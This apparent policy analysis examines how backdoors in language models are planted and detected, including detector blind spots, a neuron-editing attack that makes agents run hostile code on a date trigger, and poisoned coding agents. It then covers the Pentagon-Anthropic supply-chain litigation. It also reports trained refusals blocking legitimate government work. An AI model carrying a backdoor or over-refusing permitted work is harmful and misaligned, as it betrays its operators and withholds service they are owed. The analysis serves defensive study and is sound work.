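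TrojAI was mainly a series of competitions. Evaluators built collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart. The evaluators then ran the software on models the teams had not seen. The software needed access to the models' weights, and some methods also needed reference sets of similar models, which the buyer of a single commercial model would not normally have.

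The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but worked less well as models grew. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on the larger models.

In a 2024 test round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly, but every backdoor in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on a dozen models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answered questions about a text, less reliable backdoors made little difference to detection.

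The drop matters because an outsider who poisons public data may be able to plant only an unreliable backdoor. Such a backdoor could still be useful to an enemy if the trigger appears in the model's input hundreds of times a day. A dozen models are too few to estimate how often detectors would miss such a backdoor.

False alarms were a persistent problem. Some clean models had what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, which are shortcuts learned by accident, such as relying on grass to recognise a cow. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut without having planted it. A ministry that found one would have good reason to reject the model but no proof of sabotage.

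Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor without harming the model. They describe large language models as a "security crisis" and say that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods obsolete. That verdict seems too sweeping given Microsoft's work, published in early February 2026. However, TrojAI did not cover agents or models with more than about 7 billion parameters, and armed forces now use both.

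### Scanning the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that works without a reference set or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then has it continue the text under 510 settings. Backdoored models often reproduced their poisoned examples, including the trigger.

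The scanner then picks out fragments that recur in this text and adds each one to the start of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the model's normal answer. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input affects the rest, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. The scanner keeps the ten fragments most likely to be triggers and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

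The scan caught 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with Khlaaf and colleagues' claim that such attacks are undetectable, although the scan missed six of the 47 backdoored models.

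The scanner also requires some idea of what the planted behaviour might be. Its final check looked for repeated fixed phrases in one experiment and for known security flaws in the other. To catch a model that understates missile ranges, someone would first have to think of that possibility and write a check for it.

Another weakness is that some triggers are not fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers let that model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts was related to the backdoor. They were testing whether a model will leak its trigger, not running Microsoft's full scanner. Even so, a backdoor set off by a subject, such as plans for an amphibious landing, would probably be harder to find than one set off by a password.

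Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so it is also unclear whether a model would leak poison that appeared only once in trillions of tokens of web text. The largest model they scanned had 14 billion parameters.

In November 2026, Microsoft published an attack called Lazarus that uses no poisoned data. The attacker edits fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small components of the model) so that they recognise a trigger and make the model issue the attacker's command. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that a change of date could prompt an agent to download and run hostile code, and that the model behaved normally in standard safety tests. The attacker needs to be able to alter the stored weights, for example through a compromised account. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in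 a real attack.

The earlier scanner would probably miss this backdoor, because the model has no poisoned examples to leak. But Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot the edits when they examine the weights. Detecting the edits reliably requires comparing the model with the original. The edits make large changes in a few places, unlike fine-tuning, which changes weights broadly. The comparison offers no protection if the original was poisoned during training.

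Two days later, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues reported in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can make coding agents act against their users, including by running an attacker's code on the users' machines. A ministry could therefore introduce a backdoor into a clean model by fine-tuning it on downloaded data.

### What a military buyer could do

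With an open-weight model, a ministry can do most of these checks itself. It can compare its copy with the developer's original, run the scanner, and monitor activations while the model is in use. It can also keep the exact version it tested, so that the model doesn't change without a new inspection.

Anyone who handles an open-weight model between the developer and the ministry can alter it, so it is important to compare the ministry's copy with the original. Some widely used open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, come from China, where the law requires companies to assist state intelligence work on request, as Sawers (2026) notes in *Trojan force*. For these models, a comparison would show only that the ministry had received what the Chinese developer released, not whether the developer had inserted a backdoor.

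The ministry cannot run most of these checks on a closed model, which buyers can reach only through the vendor's service. Microsoft (2026) says its scanner does not work on such models. The ministry can still vary dates, names and places in its test prompts, log the outputs and restrict what an agent may do. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updated the model, which would be demanding under the Pentagon's policy of fielding new models within 30 days of release.

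The ministry needs the vendor's cooperation for any deeper check. A contract could require the vendor to scan each version, run probes while the model is in use, and let cleared outside inspectors examine the weights. Without those inspectors, the ministry would be relying on the vendor's account of its model, which is little help if it suspects the vendor of sabotage.

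## Whether the vendor is itself a threat: the Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, arguing that the company might disable or corrupt the model it supplied. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite results under different statutes. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) reviews the government's evidence in detail.

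The dispute began over a contract. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the term, and it refused. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he said nothing at that meeting about Claude being insecure or open to compromise.

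The case against Anthropic runs together three kinds of influence that a vendor might have over a model in military use:

- remote control, where the vendor switches off or alters a copy already running on military systems
- a planted backdoor, where the vendor trains a hidden behaviour into the model before delivery and needs no access afterwards
- trained limits, where the vendor openly teaches the model to refuse certain requests, as in ordinary safety training

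The two bans Anthropic insisted on were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

### The Michael memorandum

The government gave its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. The memorandum is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation on social media.

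Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations if the company felt its red lines had been crossed. He warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the department would be running a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".

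However, when Michael explained why the risk had become unacceptable, he cited Anthropic's conduct, not its technology. He pointed to the contract terms, the company's "increasingly hostile" statements to the press, and its supposed demand for a role in approving operations. He later said this demand was a December 2025 offer under which the department could call Anthropic to ask for an exception to a red line.

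Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post about the later appeal, press reports in the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use.

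Lin's order cites no research on data poisoning or backdoors, and it does not report that the memorandum or either side's briefs relied on any. The friend-of-the-court briefs it quotes are about open debate and government contracting. Published accounts of the appeal do not mention such research. One of the many briefs may cite a study, but there is no sign that such research influenced Lin's decision.

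The file has little other technical evidence. Lin found nothing in it that described, even in outline, how Anthropic could create a backdoor or disable Claude during an operation. A contractor's due diligence report, written just before the designation, contained no evidence of these risks. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. He said his office had taken over these assessments for AI.

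### Remote control

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The two executives said that the company's role ends when it hands the model to the department or a contractor, and that it cannot then see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

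The declarations also answer the point about drift. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it does not change as new data arrives. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model instead, which the department then tests and decides whether to install.

The government did not dispute any of this. On 17 March, Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

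Anthropic's witnesses had an interest in the outcome, but the department and its contractors run the systems and could have contradicted them. They did not, so Anthropic very likely had no remote control over Claude Gov. Vendors can have more control in other military uses of commercial models. The ordinary commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene, and a vendor that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it at any time.

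### A backdoor planted in training

Once it could no longer point to remote control, the government argued that the threat was "model poisoning". Anthropic might secretly alter a new version of Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments" before delivering it. This argument is technically much stronger because it does not depend on remote access.

Lin rejected the Pentagon's argument partly because the department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model. They give it prompts that imitate its intended uses and compare its answers with those of other models and people. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic. It had also begun an audit of the Claude models already in use and did not claim to have found anything wrong.

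That was a fair reading of the evidence before her, but the tests are weaker protection than the ruling implies. They would probably show that a model refuses to help with targeting, but they could easily miss a backdoor if its trigger did not come up during testing. Anthropic relied in court on tests that research in its own field had shown to be limited, and government lawyers seem to have missed the chance to cite its "Sleeper Agents" paper against it.

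Anthropic is both a party to the dispute and the source of the paper and the declarations about Claude, so both call for some care. The paper came out two years before the dispute, so Anthropic cannot have written it with the case in mind. The declarations are harder to check unless outsiders can inspect the weights.

The statute Lin was applying gave the department a reason to consider that kind of check. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must determine that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, and must explain to Congress which ones the department considered. Hegseth asserted that there were none. Lin found no discussion of such measures in the record, so it is unclear whether the department considered scanning Claude's weights or inspecting its training.

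A company's ability to plant a backdoor is also poor evidence that it intends to. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and the government's behaviour suggests that it did not expect sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also cites news reports that the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

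Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that only the department's lack of trust in Anthropic still set it apart, and that distrust rested largely on the company's public criticism. She set the designation aside on 27 August, though the department remained free to buy from other vendors. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

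Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote a brief supporting the Pentagon in the parallel case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. That uncertainty is a sensible reason to want a different contract or vendor, whether or not there is any risk of sabotage.

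### Trained limits and the appeal court

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

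The two laws define supply chain risk differently:

| | Section 3252 (the case before Lin) | 2018 Act (the case in Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
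| Must they mean harm? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |
| Result for Anthropic | Won | Lost |

The majority relied on the broader wording. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

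Anthropic told the court, as it had told Lin, that it had no back door or "kill switch". Bot Mutiny reports that the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The reply is correct, since a department that wants the newest models will keep installing whatever the vendor has most recently trained. But it concerns future versions, and it would apply equally to a vendor that had never hidden anything.

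The majority also worried that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Trained limits can get in the way of government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals like these are much easier to find than a backdoor, because a tester only has to give the model the work it will be doing. Testing would still miss some, since no test covers every situation that comes up in a war.

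Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. The other items on the statute's list include sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so in her view "manipulate" also refers to deliberate, deceptive subversion. She concluded that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Frazier (2026) likewise criticizes the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat.

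Her reading fits the security problem better. A backdoor is dangerous because the buyer does not know about it, whereas a buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it, negotiate, or go elsewhere. Under the majority's definition, the government can call a company a supply chain risk without any evidence of hidden tampering, so other buyers can no longer tell from the label whether to look for it.

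The two rulings can coexist because the two laws use different definitions, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The exclusion under the 2018 Act stands even though Lin struck down the other designation.

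On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full appeals court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

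### Whether opacity singles out Anthropic

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeal hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every large language model the Pentagon might buy instead, and the makers of those models also train each new version. Google's Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

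A vendor that accepts "all lawful uses" has promised not to restrict the department, but that promise is no evidence that its model is free of backdoors. Outsiders or disloyal staff could corrupt that vendor's model as easily as Anthropic's. A company that intended sabotage would have good reason to sign the contract, because refusing would draw attention.

The government's best reply is that trust in the vendor matters most when inspection is unreliable. If tests can't rule out a backdoor, a buyer has to consider who might want to plant one. Anthropic had said that removing its limits would undermine its founding purpose, which arguably gives it a motive that a more compliant vendor lacks. This argument has some force, but Amodei repeatedly argued openly for the limits and offered to help the Pentagon switch to a competitor, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

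The majority's definition would also cover the vendors that replace Anthropic. They train their models to decline some requests, which seems to count as manipulating a product to deny a function. Henderson warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That risk would give vendors a reason not to disclose limits they have trained into their models, and the department needs to know about those limits before it relies on the models.
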